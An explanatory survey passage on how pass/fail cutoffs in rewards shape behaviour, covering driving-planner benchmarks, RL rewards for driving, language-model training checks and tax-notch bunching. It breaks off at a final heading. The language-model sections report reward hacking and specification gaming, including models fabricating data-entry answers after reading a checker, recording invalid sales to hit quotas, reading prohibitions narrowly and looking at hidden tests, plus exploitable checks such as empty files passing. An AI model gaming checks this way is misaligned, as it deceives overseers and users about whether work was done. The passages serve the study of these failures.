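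NAVSIM's simulator adds no random disturbances, so by the margin formula given earlier, a planner with perfect knowledge of the scene would need no margin. Real planners have to estimate the edge of the road and the movements of other cars, and their errors act like noise.

### Ten centimetres

Suppose a car makes 90% of the reference planner's progress and passes every test. At its closest, it is 5.05 m behind a slower car and approaching at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.01 seconds. The table changes one detail of this drive at a time.

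| Drive | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest gap 5.05 m | (5 + 4.5 + 2) / 12 | 0.958 |
| Closest gap 4.95 m | (0 + 4.5 + 2) / 12 | 0.542 |
| Gap 5.05 m, jerk just over a limit | (5 + 4.5 + 0) / 12 | 0.792 |
| Gap 5.05 m, one corner 1 cm off the road | 0 × (5 + 4.5 + 2) / 12 | 0 |

Here, a 10 cm difference in the gap changes the score by 0.417 points, but widening the gap to 50 m with the same progress would leave the score at 0.958.

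A planner can sometimes score higher by failing a test. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that failing any of the multiplied terms brings the whole score to zero, while the added terms allow compromises. Failing comfort lowers the score by 2/12 and full progress adds 5/12, so an uncomfortable drive scores higher if it raises progress by more than 0.4. Time to collision has the same weight as progress, so extra progress alone can at most make up for failing it. But if passing the time-to-collision test requires braking hard enough to fail comfort, the planner scores higher by failing time to collision whenever this gains more than 0.6 in progress.

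### Planners trained on the score

*ReCogDrive* (2025) uses the NAVSIM score directly as its reward. The planner first learns to imitate human driving. It then generates several paths for each scene, and training favours those that score well relative to the others.

Zhu and colleagues examined how this kind of training changes driving. They took planners that other teams had released and compared versions trained by imitation with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on the NAVSIM score or something close to it. The table shows four of these pairs. The last three columns don't count toward the original score. Jitter measures how much the planned path wobbles, so lower is better.

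| Planner | Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

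The first three planners scored higher after training but kept to their lane less well and planned more erratic paths, although Qwen-Drive's small change in direction could be chance. NoRD improved on every measure in the table, but it had started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve.

The planners generally stayed well within the comfort limits, and comfort failed in only 410 of 291,504 cases. For both versions of DiffusionDrive and for the recorded human drivers, the comfort measure closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit. A controller in the simulator smooths out much of the roughness when it steers the car along the planned path. After training, average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in ReCogDrive's plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated drives. One of the six comfort checks can't fail, because the simulator's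 model of the car always sets sideways acceleration to zero.

The researchers instead found that driving behavior drifted within the range that passes the comfort test. On nuPlan, a related benchmark with longer drives, reinforcement learning raised a planner's average peak jerk along the direction of travel from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. The share of drives that passed the comfort test barely changed, falling from 99.9% to 99.7%. The rise in jerk was larger, from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³, when the simulated traffic reacted to the car. These values are still low, and the planner also became better at staying on the road, so passengers might well accept the extra jerk.

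Ties were common too. The newer DiffusionDrive chooses from 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, multiple candidates shared the highest score, and the average tie included about 147 paths. Some of the tied paths were much more jittery than others.

A continuous comfort term would not have changed the ranking of the two DiffusionDrive versions. Zhu and colleagues rescored the same drives with three continuous measures of comfort, and the newer version kept 65% to 98% of its lead. They didn't retrain any planner on these measures, so the result doesn't show how a planner would drive if every improvement in comfort raised its reward.

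The clearest gap in the original NAVSIM score was that it didn't check the direction of travel. The researchers built 42 pairs of drives that matched on everything the score measured, but one drive in each pair went an average of 8.8 m against the traffic. The average scores differed by 0.00002. NAVSIM's second version multiplies the score by a mark for direction. When a planner called TOAD searched for paths that did well on the new score, its average mark for direction rose slightly instead of falling.

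NoRD's improvement shows that the pass/fail tests worked as intended. The share of its drives with no disqualifying failure rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Progress in those drives hardly changed, and the car drove slightly slower. Nearly all the gain in reported progress came from drives that no longer scored zero.

The study didn't measure distance to the road's edge or to other cars, where a driver would gain most from staying right at a limit. The poorer lane keeping is consistent with planners using more of the road's width, but it doesn't show how close they came to the edge.

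Some of the gains also disappeared when the simulator executed the plans differently. In 288 difficult scenes, the planners made a new plan every half second. With the smoothing controller, reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes where Qwen-Drive left the road, from 66 to 27. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, reinforcement learning increased that number from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal in their scores, while NoRD and TOAD improved either way. The controller may have been hiding faults in the plans, but Zhu and colleagues say they haven't isolated the cause.

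### When crashing beats staying parked

NAVSIM's multiplied terms stop a planner from making up for a crash with more progress. Most rewards written for training add their terms instead, so the penalty for a crash depends on the weights. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details.

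Eight sanity checks were applied. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for behaviour that is only a means to good driving, without a guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 clearly paid for such behaviour, and none of the eight studied closely gave a guarantee |
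| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept only a reasonable risk? | None of 9 did |
| Do agents learn to exploit loopholes? | One mild case |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error on the agent's behaviour? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
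| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

The risk check compares three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when a fraction $p$ of drives succeed and

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

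Rearranging gives the number of successes per crash at which driving breaks even:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the denominator is what a success gains.

In a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection, the agent loses 0.01 points per 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit earns −1. Compared with waiting, a crash loses 9.1 points and a success gains 1.8, so driving breaks even at about five successes per crash. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so the break-even rate is one collision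 every 0.11 km, counting half a crossing for the crash itself.

This result depends on the time limit. The same paper allows 60 seconds when the agent's view is blocked. Waiting that long earns −3, so with the other numbers unchanged, driving earns as much as waiting on average at fewer than two successes per crash. A longer time limit lowers the reward for waiting the full time but doesn't change the collision penalty.

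The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one collision per km, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. To break even at that driver's crash rate, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

Under all nine rewards, a successful drive earns more than a crash, so an agent trained on them should drive safely if it can. The fault matters when the agent can't drive safely and ought to stay put. One of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

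Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a huge penalty could teach an agent early in training never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

### Faults of weight and faults of shape

The intersection reward has its cutoff in the right place, because a collision is far worse than a near miss, but the penalty for a crash is too small. Replacing the cutoff with a smooth curve would not fix this.

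Other rewards in the review have the wrong shape. To encourage smooth driving, LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 points for every 0.1-second step in which the car accelerates, no matter how hard. But if the car can choose how hard to accelerate, gaining 2 m/s at a gentle 0.5 m/s² takes 40 steps and loses 4 points, while gaining it at a harsh 5 m/s² takes 4 steps and loses only 0.4. Raising the weight would increase the advantage of accelerating hard. A penalty that grew with the square of the acceleration would fix this.

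Removing a flat region can also do harm. In a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues tried a reward that fell steadily as the car moved away from the middle of the track. They reported that the car stayed near the middle and didn't take the best line through bends. They also tested two other versions. One had no penalty for distance until the car was half the road's width from the middle, and the other replaced that boundary with a sigmoid, much like a soft split. As long as the car stays on the track, its position matters only because it affects how fast the car can go, so a flat region describes the true objective better than a slope.

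### Rules that really are abrupt

Defenders of cutoffs can point out that driving itself has them. A car either touches a pedestrian or doesn't, and either enters a junction on red or doesn't. A reward without a jump at these points would misrepresent the task, and a car that stops right at a stop line is obeying the law.

This defence works for collisions and red lights, but much less well for comfort and time to collision, where the designer has set a sharp cutoff even though discomfort and danger change gradually. No passenger would notice jerk rising from 8.36 to 8.38 m/s³, and being 1.01 seconds from a collision is about as dangerous as being 0.99 seconds away.

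Even when a cutoff marks a real difference, the outcomes past it still vary in severity. NAVSIM gives zero for hitting a pedestrian at 2 m/s, for hitting one at 15 m/s, and for putting a single corner 1 cm off the road. If every available path fails one of these tests, braking doesn't improve the planner's score. LeTS-Drive handles collisions better, deducting $1000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second. That is 500 points for the slightest touch, 1,500 at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. The constant term penalises any contact, and the squared term makes the penalty smaller if the car slows down when it can no longer avoid a crash.

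NAVSIM scores driving on the wrong side by the largest distance the car travels against traffic within about one second. Less than 2 m gets full marks, less than 6 m gets half, and anything more gets zero. Distance is not added up beyond that one-second window, so a car moving at a fast walking pace could stay on the wrong side indefinitely and get full marks. The lane-keeping test in the second version has a similar gap. It fails a car that stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its route for two seconds, but the count restarts whenever the car comes back within 0.5 m, so a car could spend 1.9 seconds out of every two beyond the limit and pass.

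A designer can also rank the rules instead of adding up penalties. The planner compares two paths on the most important rule, such as avoiding collisions, and moves to the next rule only if they tie, so no amount of progress can make up for a crash. Ranking works best with graded measures of how badly a path breaks each rule. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the car has to cross a solid line to get past. One path crosses the line by 0.5 m for 3 seconds, and another crosses it by 2 m for 6 seconds. A pass/fail test scores them the same, while multiplying metres by seconds gives 1.5 for the first and 12 for the second.

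However, a strict ranking reintroduces an abrupt change. If not crossing the line ranks above making progress, waiting behind the van for ever beats both paths. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of a collision, the car should stay parked, because every drive carries some risk. The designer therefore has to set another cutoff for how much risk or rule-breaking is acceptable.

NAVSIM's second version handles cases like the van by giving the planner full marks on any test where the human driver scored zero in the same scene (*PlanWAM*, 2026). This excuses sensible exceptions, but it ignores how large the planner's violation is. If the human put one wheel over the kerb, the planner can drive along the pavement and still get full marks for staying on the drivable area.

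Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the consequences of a drive in money, which avoids the need to rank violations. For deaths, they cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. Traffic violations are harder to price, because they can lead to fines, time in court or prison, and those penalties leave out the harm to other people. If the reward penalizes speeding only by the amount of the fine, the car will also speed whenever the time saved is worth more than the fine.

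Another option is to keep the rules separate from the main reward and adjust their weights during training, as in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). In a small grid world, training was steadier when the method first compared each attempt with the others on the reward and on each rule separately, then added up the weighted results. Adding the penalties to the reward first gave them a larger and less predictable influence than their nominal weights implied, and the agent performed worse. This result does not show which driving rules should come first.

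### Showing experts where a reward fails

A designer's first reward function, whatever its form, will probably fail in some situation they didn't think of. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tested a way to find such situations early. In their simulation, a car must merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway that also has two other cars and two traffic cones. The designer chooses the weights for a reward that sums six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other vehicles.

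The method treats the designer's weights as evidence about the right ones. If $\tilde w$ stands for the chosen weights and $w$ for a candidate for the right ones, it assumes for a single environment that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta R_w(\xi_{\tilde w})}.$$

Here $\xi_{\tilde w}$ is the path the car takes under the chosen weights, $R_w$ is the reward that path would earn under the candidate, and $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. Candidates that would score the car's path poorly become unlikely, but many usually remain because different weights can produce the same path in one environment. The method then searches for a new environment that best distinguishes the remaining candidates and shows it to the designer.

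Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution revised their rewards over four rounds, in environments chosen by He and Dragan's method, at random, or by how close the obstacles were. The researchers then ran the resulting rewards in new environments and used seven true/false tests to count violations such as speeding, collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations on average. The count is a rough measure because it adds up violations at every step, so two steps in the wrong lane count for more than a collision that lasts one step.

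The researchers deliberately kept the seven tests out of the reward because some violations are justified, such as braking hard at the sight of an accident, and because the tests miss some bad driving, such as tailgating. Several of the environments the experts rated as the worst failures involved no violation, and in three of them the car narrowly avoided a collision. The reward penalises closeness to other cars gradually, so a cutoff didn't cause these near misses. The weights made a small gap worth the risk, and the collision test couldn't detect the problem because the cars never touched.

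## Pass/fail rules in language-model training

A checker that scores a language model on maths, programming or computer tasks usually gives a single score to the whole response, which may be thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long. As in a reward tree, all responses with the same test results earn the same reward.

### What the checks measure

*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training method from ByteDance and its university partners, uses one of the simplest rewards. A response to a maths problem earns 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. The team rewrote the problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can compare reliably. If the correct answer is 42, a careful proof, a lucky guess and an argument with two errors that cancel out all earn 1 when they end in 42. Gibberish and a nearly perfect solution that ends in 41 both earn −1.

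Some developers add a format test. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between designated tags. A program can pass unit tests by solving the problem or by merely looking up the expected outputs. To tell the two apart, the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

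Longer checks award points for parts of a task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, built 32,112 tasks for agents that operate a computer, each with its own reward script. One script, for a spreadsheet of expenses, awards up to 0.20 points for highlighting six rows in yellow:

| Yellow rows | Points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.20 |
| 7 or 8 | 0.10 |
| 9 or more | 0 |

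This test counts the yellow rows but doesn't check which rows are yellow, so any six would pass. Another test awards 0.15 points for at least 45 formulas in a column, and nothing for 44. It counts any cell whose text contains an equals sign and an asterisk, so 45 copies of "=1*1" would pass. These gaps are visible in the code, but the researchers don't report any agent exploiting them.

### Scores compared within a group

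Many developers train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Wang and Xiong's code adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

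If one of eight responses passes and earns 1 while the rest fail and earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The passing response gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failing response gets −0.38.

| Passes among eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

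The advantages would be the same with rewards of 100 and 0, or 1 and −1, because the division removes the scale. So, unlike in the altitude example, a larger jump doesn't strengthen the signal, at least when the pass/fail test is the only source of reward.

The same division also magnifies small differences. If all eight responses are correct but one loses 0.001 points for its length, that response gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. A minor term that breaks a tie can therefore matter as much on one question as correctness does on another.

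*DAPO* avoids this by discarding every question that all or none of the responses answer correctly, and drawing new questions until the batch is full. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, this step raised accuracy from 42% to 50%. The team had found that the share of questions with only correct responses kept growing during training, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch.

However, refilling the batch doesn't help the model learn from the discarded questions. With 16 responses per question, as in *DAPO*, a model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 85% of groups, and one that succeeds 99% of the time gets all 16 right equally often. Such groups provide no gradient, like flat regions of the reward in continuous control. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises refilling for concentrating training on questions of medium difficulty, and adapts the sampling to each question.

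### The length limit as a cutoff

Developers cap the length of a response, and the training program cuts off anything longer. By default, the *DAPO* team gave these truncated responses a penalty, which creates a cutoff at the maximum length. They objected that this adds noise, because a sound line of reasoning can lose reward merely for being long. Their alternative adds a graded penalty to the reward for correctness. For a response of $n$ tokens, with the team's settings, it is

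$$R_{\text{length}}(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - n}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & n > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

The table compares the total reward for a correct line of reasoning under the two schemes, assuming that truncation removes the final answer and that a hard limit simply treats a truncated response as wrong.

| Length in tokens | Hard limit | Graded penalty |
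|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 | 1 |
| 17,408 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 18,432 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 0 |
| Over 20,480 | −1 | −2 |

With the hard limit, the reward doesn't fall as a response approaches the cutoff. With the graded penalty, every token beyond 16,384 lowers the reward slightly, so the model can learn to shorten its responses before any are cut off. The reward still drops by two points at 20,480 tokens. A correct response that just fits earns 0, while a short wrong one earns −1, so the penalty doesn't make giving up early worthwhile.

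Accuracy on AIME rose from 30% to 36% when the team left truncated responses out of training instead of penalising them. Another change brought it to 38%, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41%. Because the team added each change on top of the previous ones, the last gain compares the graded penalty with ignoring truncated responses, not directly with the hard limit.

### A check that an empty file would pass

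Reward code can be exploitable before any agent trains on it. For each task in *CUA-GYM*, one language model prepares the starting state and an example of the finished state, and another writes the reward script. In early prototypes, the second model could see the first model's setup code, and it sometimes wrote poor checks. One check awarded 0.3 points if a file called report.xlsx existed, regardless of its contents, so an agent could have earned those points by creating an empty file.

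The system now rejects this pattern automatically before training. It also requires each script to score 0 on the starting state and 1 on the finished one, but that wouldn't necessarily catch the fault. If the report is missing at the start and present at the end, a script that checks only whether the report exists passes both tests, and neither test covers an empty file.

Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some loose checks may remain. In one of their published examples, an agent has to sort six files into folders, and it earns points if each filename appears in the right folder and no longer on the desktop. The check doesn't examine the files' contents, so an agent could delete the originals and create empty files with the same names. This would earn the same reward, though an agent has little reason to do it because moving the files is easier.

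### Do models learn the letter of the rule?

Wang and Xiong tested whether plain-language rules would still work when used to train a model. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain why people or models had preferred one response to another, extracted rules from its reasoning, and merged the duplicates. One rule is to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. During training, a smaller language model marks each response 0 or 1 on each rule. The average mark is multiplied by 10, reduced by 7.5, and added to the score from a conventional learned reward model. With 25 rules, for instance, meeting one more would add 0.4 points, however narrowly the response met it.

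The researchers trained for two passes over the data and compared the results with three versions of GRPO that used only the learned reward model, some with adjustments for length. A separate model judged how often each trained model beat its starting point. After step 52, this win rate began to fall in two of the three comparison runs but stayed high in the run with rules. Scores on every rule rose during training without a visible loss of quality.

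This is modest evidence that rules resist reward hacking. The third comparison run also stayed high on this test without any rules, because its training settings controlled length. On a second benchmark, the run with rules was about 5 points ahead of all three. But each method had only one run, and each evaluation used only 128 examples, so a win rate near 77% has a standard error of almost 4 points. One of the runs that declined had a length penalty with no flat region, so a smooth penalty wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

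Less encouraging evidence comes from models after training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. Several have a clear cutoff:

- In a sales task, the valid sales fall short of a quota, so a model can reach it only by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's.
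- In a data-entry task, one of the files with instructions is empty, but the checking script tests only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then invented a summary of the missing article.
- In two programming tasks, one unit test expects a wrong output, and a program that passes every test counts as an exploit.

All the leading models the researchers tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploits rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming and data entry but 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the models without this training sometimes made too little progress in complicated tasks to exploit anything.

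Clearer instructions helped, but more in some tasks than in others. When told to skip any task they couldn't solve, models fabricated data-entry answers less than 3% of the time, except for Grok, which did so 7% of the time. Telling models not to record invalid sales brought that exploit close to zero, while similar instructions had less effect in programming. The sales measure records whether a model reached the quota, so it doesn't show whether models stopped just past it.

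Newer models can also read a prohibition narrowly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes a run in which GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of a folder, considered whether it could still run the files inside. The prompt's wording also affected how often GPT-5.6 Sol looked at hidden tests or solutions, which it did in 15.9% of runs with one version, 5.7% with another and none with a third.

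### Unclear examples and reward cutoffs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that hacking increases at "decision boundaries". They use the term for questions about images where it is unclear whether a model should answer or refuse, not for a cutoff in the reward. A labelling model had rated these questions as low or medium risk.

The simplest reward depends on the question's label, which the trained model can't see, and on whether the response contains a phrase from a fixed list of refusals.

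| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |

If a question is either risky or harmless, refusing earns more on average than answering when the chance that it is risky exceeds one third. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were risky, so refusing everything would earn an average of 0.12 points and answering everything would earn −0.12. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would earn about 2. With 260 ambiguous questions in the training set, refusing everything earns 0.72 and answering everything earns about zero.

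Adding ambiguous questions to both training and evaluation raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. The two evaluation sets had 320 and 512 questions, so the difference could be due to chance, but the rate also rose with other models and rewards. However, the judge counts a refusal as hacking if the reference response answers the question, and the reference responses to ambiguous questions answer them with a short safety note. The reward thus gave the model 1.5 extra points for behaviour the judge counted as hacking.

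A second reward gave more points for answering ambiguous questions than for refusing them, and added points for sharing words with the reference response. The smallest model's hacking rate was lower under this reward, but it still rose from 25.5% to 30.6% with ambiguous questions. This is better evidence that ambiguity increases hacking, though ambiguous questions may simply be harder for both the model and its judge.

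The rewards do have a length cutoff. A response gains 0.1 points if it has more than five words, and loses 0.01 points for every word. Taken alone, these terms make six words the best length. A stock refusal of eight words gains 0.02 points, while a 50-word answer loses 0.40. Yao and colleagues don't report how many responses stopped just past five words, so the cutoff's effect is unknown.

### When another model applies the test

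The comparison with reward trees works best when a program checks something it can count, such as tokens or formulas. An aircraft at altitude 51 is one unit above a cutoff at 50, but nobody can measure how far a response is from the boundary of a rule such as "asks for clarification when the request is ambiguous". That boundary also moves, because a language model decides whether the response meets the rule.

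Wang and Xiong measured this by having their checker judge the same responses 100 times with random sampling on. On average, about 83% of its verdicts agreed with the majority, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They turned sampling off for training, so a given response should always get the same verdict, but two equally good responses with different wording may still get different ones.

Noise can help the learner, as in the altitude example, if it makes clearer responses pass more often. But group-relative training also amplifies the noise. Suppose eight equally good responses each have an 83% chance of passing. In about 77% of such groups, some responses will pass and others will fail, and training will then favour the ones that passed even though they are no better.

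A less noisy check can be easier to exploit. Yao and colleagues gave responses extra points for mentioning objects visible in the image. When a program checked this by matching words, the hacking rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes, since a response can list objects without using them to answer. When a language model judged whether the response was based on the image, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The second experiment used chart questions instead of safety questions, so the type of check may not explain the whole difference.

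Some developers combine both kinds of test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programming tasks in which a model examines every submission that passes the unit tests, and any submission it judges to be a successful hack earns zero. This stops some exploits from earning the full reward, but an honest solution can lose its entire reward if the judge makes a mistake.

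## Bunching at institutional cutoffs

Tax authorities, schools and hospital regulators also attach rewards and penalties to cutoffs. When a benefit starts at a particular income, test score or waiting time, unusually many cases often fall just on the favourable side. Economists call this pattern bunching. They have measured it in the records of millions of people and found ways to distinguish real changes in behaviour from misreported figures.

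### Notches and kinks

A notch is a cutoff at which a payoff changes by a lump sum. A kink is a cutoff at which the payoff starts to rise or fall at a different rate, without a jump. In the Chase reward, the altitude penalty creates a notch at 50, and the distance term has a kink at 20.

Most income taxes have kinks, because a higher rate applies only to the income above a threshold. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studies years when Pakistan's income tax had notches. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so one extra rupee of income could raise the tax bill by thousands.

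For self-employed people, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at an income of 300,000 rupees. Suppose it went from 5% to 7.5%. Someone earning exactly 300,000 would keep 285,000, and someone earning one rupee more would keep about 277,500. If $z^*$ is the cutoff, $t$ the rate below it and $\Delta t$ the increase, a person has to earn

$$\frac{\Delta t\, z^*}{1 - t - \Delta t}$$

above the cutoff to get back to the same take-home pay. Here that is 8,108 rupees. Between 300,000 and 308,108, people do more work for less money, so nobody who understood the tax and could control their income would choose to be there. Kleven and Waseem call this range strictly dominated.

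If the higher rate applied only to income above 300,000, a person earning 308,000 would pay an extra 200 rupees instead of 7,700. The incentive to stop at a kink is therefore much weaker. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching at only two kinks in the American income tax. One was the threshold where the tax begins. The other was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where only the self-employed bunched. A simple model of tax evasion could explain the results.

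Notches cause larger distortions, and Slemrod (2013) argues in *Buenas notches* that they are worse for welfare unless they reduce administrative costs or it matters that people notice the rule.

### The spike and the gap

Suppose a company pays a bonus of 1,000 to every employee who scores at least 60 on a test, and raising a score by one point takes extra effort that an employee values at 100. An employee who would have scored 57 without extra effort can reach 60 with effort worth 300, and comes out 700 ahead. One who would have scored 50 breaks even, and one who would have scored 45 doesn't try, because reaching 60 would take effort worth 1,500. Nobody makes an extra effort to score above 60, because the next point would take effort worth another 100 and earn nothing.

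Everyone from 50 to 60 therefore moves to exactly 60. If there were 30 employees at each point on the scale before the bonus, 300 people leave the range and form a spike at the cutoff. (With a tax notch, the spike is just below the cutoff and the gap above it.)

In real data, the gap is never empty, because some employees haven't heard about the bonus and others have no time to study. The table shows what happens if 60% of employees can't adjust.

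| | No bonus | Everyone can adjust | 60% cannot adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scoring between 50 and 60 | 300 | 0 | 180 |
| Extra people at 60 | 0 | 300 | 120 |

The gap still contains 180 of the expected 300 people, so 60% didn't respond. If everyone had been able to, the spike in the last column would have been 120 / 0.4 = 300 extra people. At 30 people per point, that means employees were willing to move 10 points for the bonus. Dividing only the observed 120 by 30 would give 4 points and put the cost of a point at 250 instead of 100.

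However, some people left in the gap may be there by choice. If a point costs an employee 200, moving up from 52 isn't worth it, even for someone who knows about the bonus. Kleven and Waseem avoid this problem by measuring the share who don't respond only inside the strictly dominated range, where no preference about work and money could justify staying. That share is probably still an underestimate for people further from the cutoff, who gain less by moving and so can be stopped by a smaller obstacle.

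### Estimating the smooth curve

The employer in the example knows how many people would have had each score without the bonus. Researchers usually have to estimate this. They sort people into narrow bands of income or score, set aside the bands near the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and use it to fill in the part they left out:

$$n_j = \sum_{i=0}^{p} \beta_i z_j^{\,i} + \sum_{k \in W} \gamma_k\,[j = k] + u_j.$$

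Here $n_j$ is the number of people in band $j$, $z_j$ is the band's income or score, $W$ is the set of bands near the cutoff, and $u_j$ is an error. The second sum gives each band in $W$ its own adjustment, so that these bands don't influence the curve. The first sum alone estimates what the numbers would have been without the cutoff, known as the counterfactual. The bunching is the difference between the actual and estimated numbers on the favourable side of the cutoff.

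The result depends on which bands the researcher leaves out and how flexible the curve is. In the study of Pakistani companies discussed below, from *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem reports that estimates for the main group were fairly sensitive to both choices.

Spikes can also appear for reasons unrelated to the cutoff, such as rounding. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in whole thousands, and there was a spike at 250,000 rupees, where the tax rate didn't change. Since the cutoffs were at round numbers too, an estimate that ignored rounding would have included it in the response to tax. Kleven and Waseem separately analysed the people who didn't round. For the full population, they used similar round numbers that weren't cutoffs to estimate how much rounding to expect at the cutoffs.

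Among self-employed people who didn't round, the excess in the spikes at cutoffs above about 200,000 rupees was 16 to 44 times the number of people the smooth curve predicted for a single band. Bunching also tended to be stronger where the tax rate rose more. But 50% to 80% of self-employed people and about 90% of wage earners in the dominated ranges hadn't moved. If nothing had held people back, the spikes would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners.

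People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in a dominated range, which suggests that many of the others hadn't understood the schedule. Some taxpayers made the same mistake repeatedly.

The spikes were large because the jumps in tax were large, not because people were unusually sensitive to tax. Kleven and Waseem estimated that self-employed people would raise their reported income by only about 0.1% to 0.3% if they could keep 1% more of each extra rupee.

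A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a new schedule, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at higher incomes. The spikes and gaps at the old cutoffs disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

### How people reach the favourable side

A taxpayer can get below an income cutoff by working less, by sending an invoice in January instead of December, or by leaving the invoice out of the accounts. Each adds one person to the spike just below the cutoff, but only the first changes how much work gets done, so researchers need a second source of information to tell which one happened.

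For Pakistani wage earners, Kleven and Waseem had employer-reported wages, which are harder to falsify than a taxpayer's own return. They compared bunching in these wages with bunching in taxable income and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real.

Some people also changed the category of their income. Pakistan had separate tax schedules for wage earners and the self-employed, with much lower rates for wage earners. A person whose self-employment income was below 50% of the total paid the wage earner's rate on everything. Unusually many people reported a share just below 50%, and unusually few reported one just above it. The owner of a small company might get below 50% by taking more of their income as salary, without changing the work they do.

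### The four-hour target

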